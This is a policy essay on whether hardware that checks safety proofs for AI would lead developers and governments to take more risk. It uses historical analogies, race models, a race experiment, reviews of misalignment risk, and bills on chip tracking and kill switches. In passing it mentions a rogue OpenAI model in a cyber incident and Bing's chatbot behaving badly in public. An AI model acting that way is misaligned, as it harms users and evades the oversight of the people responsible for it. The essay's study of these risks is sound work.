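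The historian Frank James explains in *Safety Underground* (2015) that the lamps let owners work deeper seams, which had more gas, and so produce more coal. In 1835 a parliamentary committee on mining accidents reported that accidents had increased since the lamp came into use. The figures usually quoted for the north-eastern coalfield are 447 deaths in the 18 years before the lamp and 538 in the 18 years after, a rise of about 20%.

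James looks instead at deaths per million tons of coal, which rose steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. Both accounts can be right, because if output grew by more than 20% between the two periods, deaths per ton fell even though more men died.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the lamp. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum, explosions were already increasing in the late eighteenth century as miners dug deeper. Owners would probably have opened some of the gassy seams without the lamp, and the men would then have worked them by candlelight. Total deaths might have risen by much more than 20%. The popular claim that the lamp killed more miners than it saved is therefore unproven, although the lamp clearly made some dangerous mining possible.

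The evidence is stronger for the complaint that people relied on the lamp instead of taking other precautions. Scientific American's *English Mine Explosions*, an old press report, describes miners who treated the lamp as "a kind of charm". After an explosion near South Shields in 1839, a local committee concluded that no lamp could make a gassy mine safe and that relying on one was a fatal error.

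The committee wanted better ventilation, but the faster airflow made the original Davy lamp more dangerous, so improving one safeguard undermined an assumption behind the other. Makers eventually enclosed the gauze in a metal bonnet, and most lamps made after 1882 had one. A change outside a chip could similarly invalidate its certificate, even if the proof contained no mistakes.

Owners had little financial reason to go beyond the lamp. When an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 men and boys in 1844, the jury called it an accident, so the owners did not have to compensate the families. The government had sent the scientist Michael Faraday to help the inquest. At the mine, he discovered that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while a candle burned nearby. He and the geologist Charles Lyell recommended drawing the gas out through special conduits, but the expense caused a political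 row. James recounts that the government presented their report to Parliament on the day of a more controversial debate, and nothing came of it.

The lamp was easier to defeat than proof-checking hardware would be, because a miner who wanted more light could open it. Mine owners also knew at least roughly how much gas their pits contained, whereas someone deploying a new AI model may have no comparable idea of what it can do.

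### Ratings written into the rules for banks

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities, and the rating agencies gave the safest portions their top grade, AAA. The grade depended on a model of how often loans would default together.

Suppose two mortgages each have a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the two always default together, it is 10%, although neither mortgage is any riskier than before. In the terms used for proof-checking hardware, the agencies' arithmetic was correct but their world model was wrong, because it gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall nationwide and cause a wave of defaults.

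Regulators had meanwhile written the grades into law. Under rules adopted in 2001, an American bank generally had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 against $100 of mortgage securities with one of the two highest grades. The same $4 could therefore support $250 of these securities, so a bank's exposure could grow even if nobody felt safer.

When house prices fell, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 lost that rating, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to find the causes of the crisis. The commission called the rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them (conclusions reproduced by the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011). It said that investors had relied on ratings "often blindly" and that some had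 to use them by law.

That last claim is hard to prove, and the commission was divided. Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, notes that four of its members dissented. One blamed government housing policy. The other three pointed to a credit bubble that had also inflated in countries with different rules, though they too listed credit rating failures among the essential causes. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports that a bipartisan Senate subcommittee, which reviewed the evidence separately, also concluded that inaccurate AAA ratings were a key cause. The ratings did a lot to spread the risks of the housing boom through the banks, though they probably didn't start the boom.

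In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that AAA mortgage securities did better than their reputation, with total losses averaging 2.3% up to 2013. This figure excludes the more complicated securities that banks built out of other mortgage securities, many of which did far worse. But even a 2.3% loss is more than the $1.60 in capital that a bank had to hold for every $100 of these securities. The protection had some value, but the rules had let banks rely on it so heavily that a fairly small error could wipe out their capital.

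Withdrawing the protection also caused harm. The Senate subcommittee found that mass downgrades a few months before the meltdown set off the collapse of the market in these securities. Holders who needed a top grade all had to sell at about the same time. If many AI systems depended on one kind of certificate and a flaw suddenly made it worthless, a regulator might have to choose between switching them all off at once and letting them run without a guarantee.

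Banks had a further reason to take risks if they expected the government to rescue them. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, an essay they call speculative, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner cite the bank bailouts and expect similar trouble where the owner of an autonomous machine does not accept full responsibility for what it does. They suggest dealing with that through liability, but add that people near a machine may also become careless just because they trust it.

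Proof-checking hardware would avoid one of the worst features of credit ratings. The bank selling a security paid for the rating and could go to another agency if it disliked the grade, whereas no fee depends on a proof checker's result. A developer could still look for the regulator with the easiest specification to meet.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest physical analogue to proof-checking hardware may be the code lock on a nuclear weapon. Late in 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and saw American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks were meant to stop anyone without the code from arming a weapon, but they did not protect against a mistaken order from someone who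 had it.

The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe grew from roughly 3,000 around 1960 to a peak of about 7,300 in 1971. The locks answered one of Congress's main objections to keeping armed aircraft on alert, so they probably made this deployment easier to justify, but it is much less clear that they made it larger. In 1957, before the locks existed, NATO had already agreed to build up the stockpile, and its governments wanted the weapons because they feared the Soviet army. Blaming the locks for the growth would require evidence that the United States would have sent fewer weapons or brought some home without them, which the growth figures alone don't provide.

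A required lock can also be installed in a way that gives no real protection. *Provably safe systems* mentions, as an example of poor security, that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". The story comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s, who wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to zeros because it worried that real codes would delay a launch. He also wrote that crews had to check that the dials still showed only zeros.

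The Air Force denies this. It told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, Foreign Policy reported in 2014. Blair had first-hand experience, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story, but its denial was specific. Tegmark and Omohundro should have presented the story as disputed. Even by Blair's account, the zeros removed only one barrier, because a launch also required two officers to turn their keys together and normally a second crew to do the same.

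Whoever is right, the motive that Blair described is believable. A commander wants the missile to work whenever the president orders a launch, and a lock can only get in the way. With proof-checking hardware, the equivalent of a code of zeros would be an empty specification. Suppose a chip demanded only a proof of this statement:

*For every input x, the program either produces an output or does not.*

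Every program satisfies the specification, so the chip would run anything, and every certificate would be valid. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the hardware and would have to read the specification to find the problem.

The comparison is limited because a weapon lock only has to recognise a code. It doesn't need a formal description of what the weapon may do once unlocked, and writing such a description for an AI is the hardest part of the AI proposal.

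### Backups that encourage people to go further

Engineers often add a second safeguard in case the first one fails. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this can make an organisation less safe. A single cause may disable both safeguards, and staff may neglect a check because they expect someone else to do it. Managers may also treat the backup as permission to run the system harder.

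The 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger fits this argument well. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the seals. Their managers overruled them and recommended a launch, partly on the grounds that the second seal would hold if the first did not. But the cold affected both seals. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and all seven astronauts died.

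This mistake is easy to make if a manager assumes that safeguards fail independently. Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. But if, one time in ten, whatever disables the first also disables the second, both fail together about once in 1,000 uses. The second safeguard then makes each use about ten times safer, but the manager thinks it is 100 times safer. If the manager then runs the system 100 times as often, there will be about ten times as many accidents as with one safeguard.

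A backup can even cause the accident. In his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan describes an American bomber that flew near Thule in Greenland in the 1960s to watch an early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the base was still there. In 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over the ice. If the plane had hit the radar, or a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders at home might have mistaken the accident for the kind of attack the bomber was there to confirm.

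Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so his examples show that backups can have these effects but not how often they do. Airliners have many backups, and flying has become much safer.

### Why airlines did better

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated passengers' risk of death in *Aviation Safety* (2020). Worldwide, it fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–17. That is a fall to about 0.044 of the earlier risk, so flying could have grown almost 23-fold before total deaths returned to their old level. It grew about eightfold. Using the break-even rule,

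*g* × *r* ≈ 8 × 0.044 ≈ 0.35,

so total deaths fell by nearly two-thirds. Safety improvements no doubt encouraged some of the extra flying, although cheaper tickets and rising incomes probably mattered more. Even if safety had caused all of the growth, deaths would still have fallen.

Airlines did use better equipment to do things that would once have been reckless. American rules long required twin-engine aircraft to stay within 60 minutes' flight of an airport in case one engine failed. As engines became more reliable, the regulator extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and later to 180. It tied each extension to measured results, so exposure grew only after the engines' record had improved. The target was about one engine shutdown per 20,000 hours of running for the 120-minute limit and about one per 50,000 for the 180-minute limit.

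The industry also learned a great deal from accidents, because investigators publish what went wrong and a crash on one airline changes equipment and training on others. The airline that crashes loses an aircraft, its crew and often its customers. Airlines notice better equipment and profit from using it more, so on Hedlund's conditions one would expect them to compensate, but regulation took away much of their freedom to do so.

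The system still fails when a certificate depends on a false assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. American investigators later found that Boeing had not properly considered how many alarms would go off at once. Regulators grounded the whole fleet after the second crash, which they could do because older aircraft were available.

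### Who decides and who learns

| Protection | Who decides how far to rely on it | Who bears most of the loss | Do failures correct mistaken beliefs? | How bad can one failure be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levees | Governments and builders | Residents and taxpayers | Seldom: people adapt to the last flood | It can ruin a city |
| Davy lamp | Mine owners | Miners and their families | Only partly: explosions were common but cost owners little | Hundreds of deaths |
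| Credit ratings | Banks, investors and regulators | Taxpayers, borrowers and workers as well as investors | Not in time: national falls in house prices were rare | It can damage the world economy |
| Nuclear weapon locks | Governments and armed forces | Anyone within reach of the weapons | Hardly ever: the feared event has not happened | It could start a nuclear war |
| Airline safety | Airlines, manufacturers and regulators | Passengers and crew, then the airline | Usually | Hundreds of deaths |

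The mining case shows that frequent failures are not enough to make people act. Mines exploded often, and everyone could count the dead, but the people who could have paid for ventilation lost little by going without it. Airlines had both frequent evidence and a strong reason to act on it.

A mandate would belong in more than one row of the table. For ordinary harms, such as a thief getting past a login program, it could work much as aviation does. Break-ins are common, victims complain, and a regulator could compare the record before and after the mandate. A release of a dangerous virus would be more like the nuclear case. Years without one would be reassuring but would provide little evidence about a risk of, say, 1 in 500 a year, because even at that risk the chance of no release in 20 years is 0.998²⁰, or about 96%.

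The same protected chip might have to guard against both kinds of harm. A hospital group could reasonably extend its use of AI because of a good record on login security or drug doses, but a government could not treat that record as evidence about catastrophes. The levee example shows why the offset alone is not enough to judge catastrophic risk. The offset there was only 0.22, but the worst flood did 22% more damage than it would have without the levee.

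## Judge how developers and governments would respond

A developer can understand exactly what a certificate covers and still release a system that the public would be better off without. The developer collects much of the profit from a release but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has reason to accept risks that the public should refuse. Mine owners were in much the same position with the Davy lamp.

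### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" of safety levels in which a developer gains from releasing an AI system but society loses. Below this range, a system is so dangerous that even an entirely selfish developer would not release it. Above it, the system is safe enough that society gains from its release.

A made-up example shows how wide the valley could be. Suppose a developer gains 10 from a release and loses 100 if the system causes a catastrophe, which has probability *p*. The developer's expected payoff is 10 − 100*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 10%. Society gains 50 from the release but loses 10,000 in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 50 − 10,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.5%.

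| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −1,950 | No |
| 5% | 5 | −450 | Yes |
| 0.4% | 9.6 | 10 | Yes |

Suppose proof-checking hardware cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, and the developer responds by releasing a system it had shelved. Society's expected loss rises from zero to 450. The break-even rule doesn't help here because exposure grew from zero, so there was no earlier harm to reduce.

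Society would gain from the release only if the hardware cut the risk from 20% to below 0.5%, a fortieth of its original level. Even a perfect proof would have to cover 97.5% of the expected harm to achieve that. The certificate discussed earlier, which covered 80% of the harm and left 20.8% of it in place, would cut the risk to about 4.2%, well inside the valley.

The same certificate would do a lot of good for a less dangerous system. If the risk started at 2%, the developer would release the system with or without protection, at an expected social loss of 150. The certificate would cut the risk to about 0.42%, and society would gain about 8. A mandate could therefore help most with moderately dangerous systems and do the most harm with very dangerous ones.

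The developer in this example understands the risk, so its problem is moral hazard. A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. If it thinks the risk is 5% when it is 15%, society's expected loss is 1,450, and the developer itself would have been better off not deploying the system.

Guest and colleagues point out that the valley also exists for regulators and anyone else who influences a release. It can also appear before training, since a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous while its developer is still building it. Expecting secure hardware could therefore lead a company to start a training run it would otherwise consider too risky.

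### What rivals do to the calculation

Competition gives a developer more reason to release. Suppose the developer will lose customers worth 15 if it stays out while a rival releases a similar system. Releasing is now worth 25 more than staying out, so the developer will accept up to a 25% chance that its own system causes a catastrophe. It would release the system with a 20% chance of catastrophe even without the hardware. The hardware then clearly helps, because it cuts the expected social loss from that release from 1,950 to 450.

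But a rival also gives the developer a reason to turn extra safety into extra capability. Robert Trager and four colleagues studied this in their safety-performance model, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web tool. In the model, each level of safety has a maximum achievable performance, and a safety breakthrough raises that maximum. Every company can then keep its performance and become safer, or keep its old level of risk and build a more powerful system. A company that chooses safety may lose to one that chooses power, so competition can eliminate the whole safety gain even if everyone knows about the breakthrough and applies it.

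The model can also produce a backfire, where total risk rises. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because the breakthrough would have to work at every level of performance and the race would need a particular kind of rule for deciding the winner. That is more reassuring than Trammell's result for developers that are holding back a lot.

Companies that are already pushing performance as far as they can, like Trammell's developer at its limit, can't trade extra safety for more performance, so it would only make them safer. Proof-checking hardware might therefore do the most good where developers are least careful. However, the safety-performance model leaves out new technology that raises the performance limit. AI has been improving quickly, and a mandate would take years to reach most machines, so a company with no room to improve performance today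 could have plenty by then.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a related model in which each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. If it spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ.

Here *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* describe how productive the computing power is, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow as the developer spends more. The exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance, and a disaster harms every developer.

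Better tools for proving things about software would raise *A*. If *A* doubles and nothing else changes, *s* rises from 4 to 8 and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 89%. With θ = 1, the developer would cancel this gain by doubling its performance. With θ = 2, a 41% increase in performance would be enough. If performance grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, the developer would need four times as much computing power when θ = 1 and twice as much when θ = 2.

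A mandate would probably also make powerful computing more expensive. Jensen and colleagues found that, when developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Developers respond to the higher price by spending less on both safety and performance. If safety gets harder fast enough as performance rises, the loss of performance matters more than the loss of safety spending. In that case, the extra cost of secure chips could itself improve safety.

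The result is less favourable to a mandate that covers only some countries, because developers elsewhere would pay less for computing. In the model, giving one of two competitors a modest price advantage can lower overall safety. A very large advantage raises it, because the leader can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety.

Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence about how safety grows with computing power than about how performance does, so their formula for safety is partly a guess. Their model also doesn't let a developer leave the race, so it cannot represent a decision to withhold a system because it is too dangerous.

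### An experiment with a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

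Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 90% group who chose Unsafe half the time would face a 45% risk.

Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe almost equally often, although the 60% group should have chosen it more often if people compensate for lower risk. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, also did not predict their choices. The 10% group seemed to behave more recklessly than the others, but from the second round on, the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for how the race was going.

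The rival's behaviour mattered more. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. In their fullest analyses, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round by roughly 80 to 90%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead seems to have raised the odds slightly, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han turned to these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these patterns.

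They then simulated a population in which the strategies that earned more became more common. When strategies spread mainly according to what they earned, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. The best strategy started with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%, and in both cases then responded to the rival. So the simulation predicts that people would compensate once they had learned which strategies earn more, even though the participants showed no difference between 60% and 90% in a short game.

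The setback in the experiment harmed only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides no evidence about the dangerous valley, where most of the harm falls on other people. Two strangers in a game are also a poor model for companies with investors and lawyers. But if developers tend to match a rival's recklessness, a mandate might reduce risk by showing each developer that the others have to follow the rules too. A flexHEG could help by producing signed reports of computing use.

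### Whether developers are holding back now

Developers can take extra risks only if they are currently holding back, and it is hard to tell how much they are. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. The models behind December's cryptographic findings were also unreleased.

A developer may keep a model unreleased because it is unfinished or too expensive to sell, rather than out of restraint, and staff may still be using it for important work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argues that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant is more likely to come from use inside the company than from customers' use. Keeping a model from customers would therefore leave most of that risk in place.

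Some policies hold back a model only until its safeguards are good enough. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before it deployed a model with dangerous capabilities. This is sensible, because there is little point in withholding a system once it is safe. But if a company accepted proof-checking hardware as one of those safeguards, better hardware would lead directly to more releases. The outcome would then depend on whether "sufficiently" meant below the developer's risk threshold of 10% or society's threshold of 0.5%.

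The best outside assessment suggests that developers have not yet faced the hardest test of their restraint. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

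Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The finding matters for a mandate because capabilities are what is most likely to change. A developer that runs a weak model without strong safeguards may not be reckless, and its behaviour is little evidence of whether it would hold back a much more dangerous one.

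That change may already have begun. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Hedlund's conditions suggest that developers would respond strongly to proof-checking hardware. They would almost certainly notice a chip that blocks their programs, and a certificate would affect them directly by letting them run a system that would otherwise be blocked. They would also have a strong financial motive, because more capable and more widely used systems earn more. Whether they would be free to take more risk depends on the other rules. A certificate for the hospital's drug-ordering agent might set a maximum dose but leave the developer free to sell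 the agent to a thousand hospitals, or to build a stronger version and seek another certificate.

So developers have more in common with the Munich taxi drivers than with ordinary commuters. But as with widened roads, their response also depends on how careful they were before. A regulator can expect an offset near zero for a system that the developer would run at full scale anyway, but should allow for an offset near 1, or even a backfire, for one that the developer is holding back only because it is dangerous. Present evidence does not show how many systems are in each group.

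### Why governments want wider use

Governments also have reasons to rely on the hardware, some of them good. In a 2025 essay for IFP, a think tank in Washington, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple argue that verification built into chips would help AI spread faster. A government that wants people to benefit from AI now has to choose between letting powerful systems spread with little oversight and supervising them in ways that intrude on privacy. Hardware could ease this choice by showing that a model had passed a safety test, or that a chip was in a permitted location, without revealing anything else.

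Today's AI market has been compared with the used-car market before odometers. Many people didn't buy because they worried that a car had been driven much further than the seller admitted. Once sellers could prove the mileage, more people were willing to buy. Similarly, a hospital might adopt an AI system if its developer could prove which model it was running and which tests that model had passed. A government might let companies export AI chips to more countries if the chips could enforce limits on their use.

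In this argument, wider use is the goal because it could speed up science and economic growth and help protect critical infrastructure. It would therefore be unfair to treat each additional user as evidence of risk compensation. If the hardware removes the danger that had kept a buyer out of the market, the sale brings a benefit without adding risk. Wider use counts as compensation only if it adds risk, and even then the benefits may justify that risk.

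Suppose a government allows chip exports to 10 countries, and exports to each country carry one unit of expected harm from theft or misuse. Verification cuts this to 0.3 units per country. The government then allows exports to 10 more countries. If they are like the first 10, total expected harm falls from 10 units to 6, and twice as many countries have the chips.

The new countries probably won't be like the first 10, because a sensible government starts with the ones it trusts most. Suppose each new country would have carried three units of harm without verification and carries 0.9 with it. The total for all 20 is then

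10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.9 = 12,

which is more than before. The government could safely have added seven countries but not ten. The same problem could arise when a hospital extends an AI agent from routine prescriptions to intensive care. The break-even rule assumes that new uses are as dangerous as old ones, so it may be too generous if people began with the easiest cases.

The odometer comparison also has a limit. An accurate odometer doesn't measure the condition of the brakes, and a buyer pleased with the mileage might not have a mechanic check the car. Some of the claims that Ammann and Dalrymple want hardware to verify, such as where a chip is or how much computing a training run used, are like mileage. They also hope that hardware could confirm that a developer had given a model safety training, which would be useful to know but would not show that the training had worked.

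A government may be a better judge than a developer because it has less to gain from any one release and more responsibility for the people who might suffer. It can still accept too much risk when harm crosses borders. Suppose a country receives 20 of the 50 units of benefit from a release and would bear 1,000 of the 10,000 units of harm from a catastrophe. Its government would accept a risk of up to 2%, which is much less than the developer's 10% but four times what is acceptable for the world. A system with a 1% risk would give the country an expected gain of 10 units and the world an expected loss of 50.

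Hedlund's last condition is especially worrying here. A regulator can stop a developer from taking more risk, but usually nobody can stop a national government unless it has agreed to a treaty.

### Whether a certificate would replace other rules

A mandate could also weaken other protections against AI risk. Guest and colleagues warn that AI safety work can create a false sense of security, leading society to neglect measures such as licensing. This could happen even if the work succeeds. People may see that today's systems are safe and conclude that AI in general is safe, although the same methods might fail on more capable systems.

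Guest and colleagues give the example of the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in 2023, which behaved badly in public. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to improve the chatbot's behaviour. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world, because many people learned about the problem and little harm resulted. Proof-checking hardware could remove warnings of this kind, as well as those from small accidents.

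A certificate could free developers from other obligations, just as an approved levee frees most borrowers from having to buy flood insurance. A legislature might, for instance, protect developers of certified systems from lawsuits. In the example of the dangerous valley, the developer loses 100 in a catastrophe and accepts a risk of up to 10%. If the certificate reduced that loss to 50, the developer would accept up to 20%, so the law would widen the valley regardless of how the hardware affected the risk.

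Licensing is also vulnerable, because a certificate looks like a licence. An official who grants a licence has to decide whether the risk of a particular use is acceptable, whereas a certificate only shows that the system meets its specification. An agency with few experts and many applications might be glad to accept the certificate in place of that decision. That would be reasonable for the login program, but for the hospital's agent, somebody would still need to ask what happens when two permitted drugs interact.

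Hardware that could confirm an evaluation's result for a specific model, without revealing the model, would make outside evaluations easier to arrange and more trustworthy. At present, as the IFP essay notes, a developer that wants an outside evaluation may have to hand over the model itself, its most valuable property. The evaluator may also have no reliable way to tell whether the developer changed the model afterwards. Evaluators could also look for dangers that a specification had missed, so a government that dropped evaluations because it had certificates would lose one of its best chances of discovering that the certificates were inadequate.

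No evidence yet shows whether a mandate would replace these rules or strengthen them, and much would depend on how legislators wrote it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a legal duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. A hardware mandate could become part of a similar bargain, and its net effect would then depend on what supporters gave up to get it.

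### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is one of two American proposals that come closer than most to a hardware mandate, though neither requires a proof of safety. It aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would let companies track their chips through inspections of the buildings that house them, statements from the companies, or signals that show where each chip is.

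The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had told him privately that the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

The government could choose one of the weaker methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year after the bill became law to require some tracking method for exported chips, and "periodic" inspections would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips. The objection is sound, and it would also apply to proof-checking hardware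 if inspectors had to confirm that nobody had replaced or altered it.

Supporters have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the plan to add three export-control measures. In early December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). The text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). These requirements apparently come from the Act. They were not yet law, but the House could vote within days.

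A protection can leave out a lot. For example, a chip can pass a location check while someone in another country rents it over the internet. The defence bill deals with this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

The bill also provides some evidence about how governments respond to verification. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Congress is therefore combining chip tracking with tighter export controls, which suggests that tracking has not made it more relaxed, at least for now. That could change once tracking works reliably and chip companies can cite it as a reason to let them sell more.

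The other proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut off those systems. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its developer to take one of these steps, after consulting two other senior officials. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the bill to a cyber incident involving a rogue OpenAI model.

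The power to shut a system down could work well alongside proof-checking hardware, because it would still be available if a certificate turned out to depend on a false assumption. It only helps if people notice the problem in time and can stop the harm. It could also encourage more risk-taking, because a manager who knows that someone can switch a system off may be more willing to switch it on. The managers of the Challenger launch took similar comfort from a second rubber seal.

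### What would run without a mandate

Supporters of a mandate have a strong reply to much of this. The dangerous valley is a concern only if the developer would not have released the system without the mandate. If competition would have pushed the developer to release it anyway, a binding mandate would protect people from a system that would otherwise have run with no protection.

The same made-up numbers show how likely this would have to be. Let *q* be the probability that the developer would release the 20% system without any hardware. Society's expected loss without a mandate is then 1,950 × *q*. With a mandate, the developer certainly releases the system, but at a 5% risk, and the expected loss is 450. The mandate is better if

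*q* > 450 / 1,950 ≈ 23%.

This still assumes that the system can get a certificate. A strict mandate would keep many systems, probably including most of today's powerful AI, off the hardware because nobody could find a proof for them. If half of the dangerous systems failed to get a certificate and stayed off the hardware, the expected loss under the mandate would fall to 225, and the mandate would be better whenever *q* was above about 12%.

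A loose mandate would lose most of this advantage. If the specification were so weak that nearly every system could pass, the hardware might cut the risk only from 20% to 15%. The developer in the first example accepts a risk of no more than 10%, so it would still not release such a system. But if it mistook the certificate for a general guarantee and released the system, society's expected loss would be 1,450, and *q* would have to be above 74% for the mandate to be worth having.

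Nobody has measured *q*. Developers already run their most capable models without proofs of safety, which suggests that many future systems would run without them too. But METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so Anthropic's willingness to run them is weak evidence of what a developer would do with a model that had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

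## Tell a meaningful proof claim from safety-washing

A developer may mistake its own certificate for a general guarantee. It may also want customers and officials to make the same mistake, because they decide how widely it can sell the system. Safety-washing means presenting work as a safety gain mainly for appearances. Proofs would be well suited to this because they sound conclusive and few people can read them.

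"Safety-washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which the activist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to criticise hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment while saving money on laundry. Reusing towels probably did save some water. Greenwashing often uses a true claim about something small to give a flattering impression of the whole business. People in AI ethics seem to have been using "safety-washing" by 2018, and it later spread among people worried about catastrophic risks.

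A reader can usually tell whether a proof claim is misleading without knowing whether anyone meant it to be. Accusing someone of bad motives calls for more caution. One objection to the term "safety-washing" is that anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, while researchers still disagree about what makes AI safe, so the accusation can become a way to attack any approach one dislikes.

### How a false sense of security arises

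Guest and colleagues treat safety-washing as one of several causes of a false sense of security. A developer may safety-wash to improve its reputation or avoid regulation and boycotts. Safety-washing is fairly easy because many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful.

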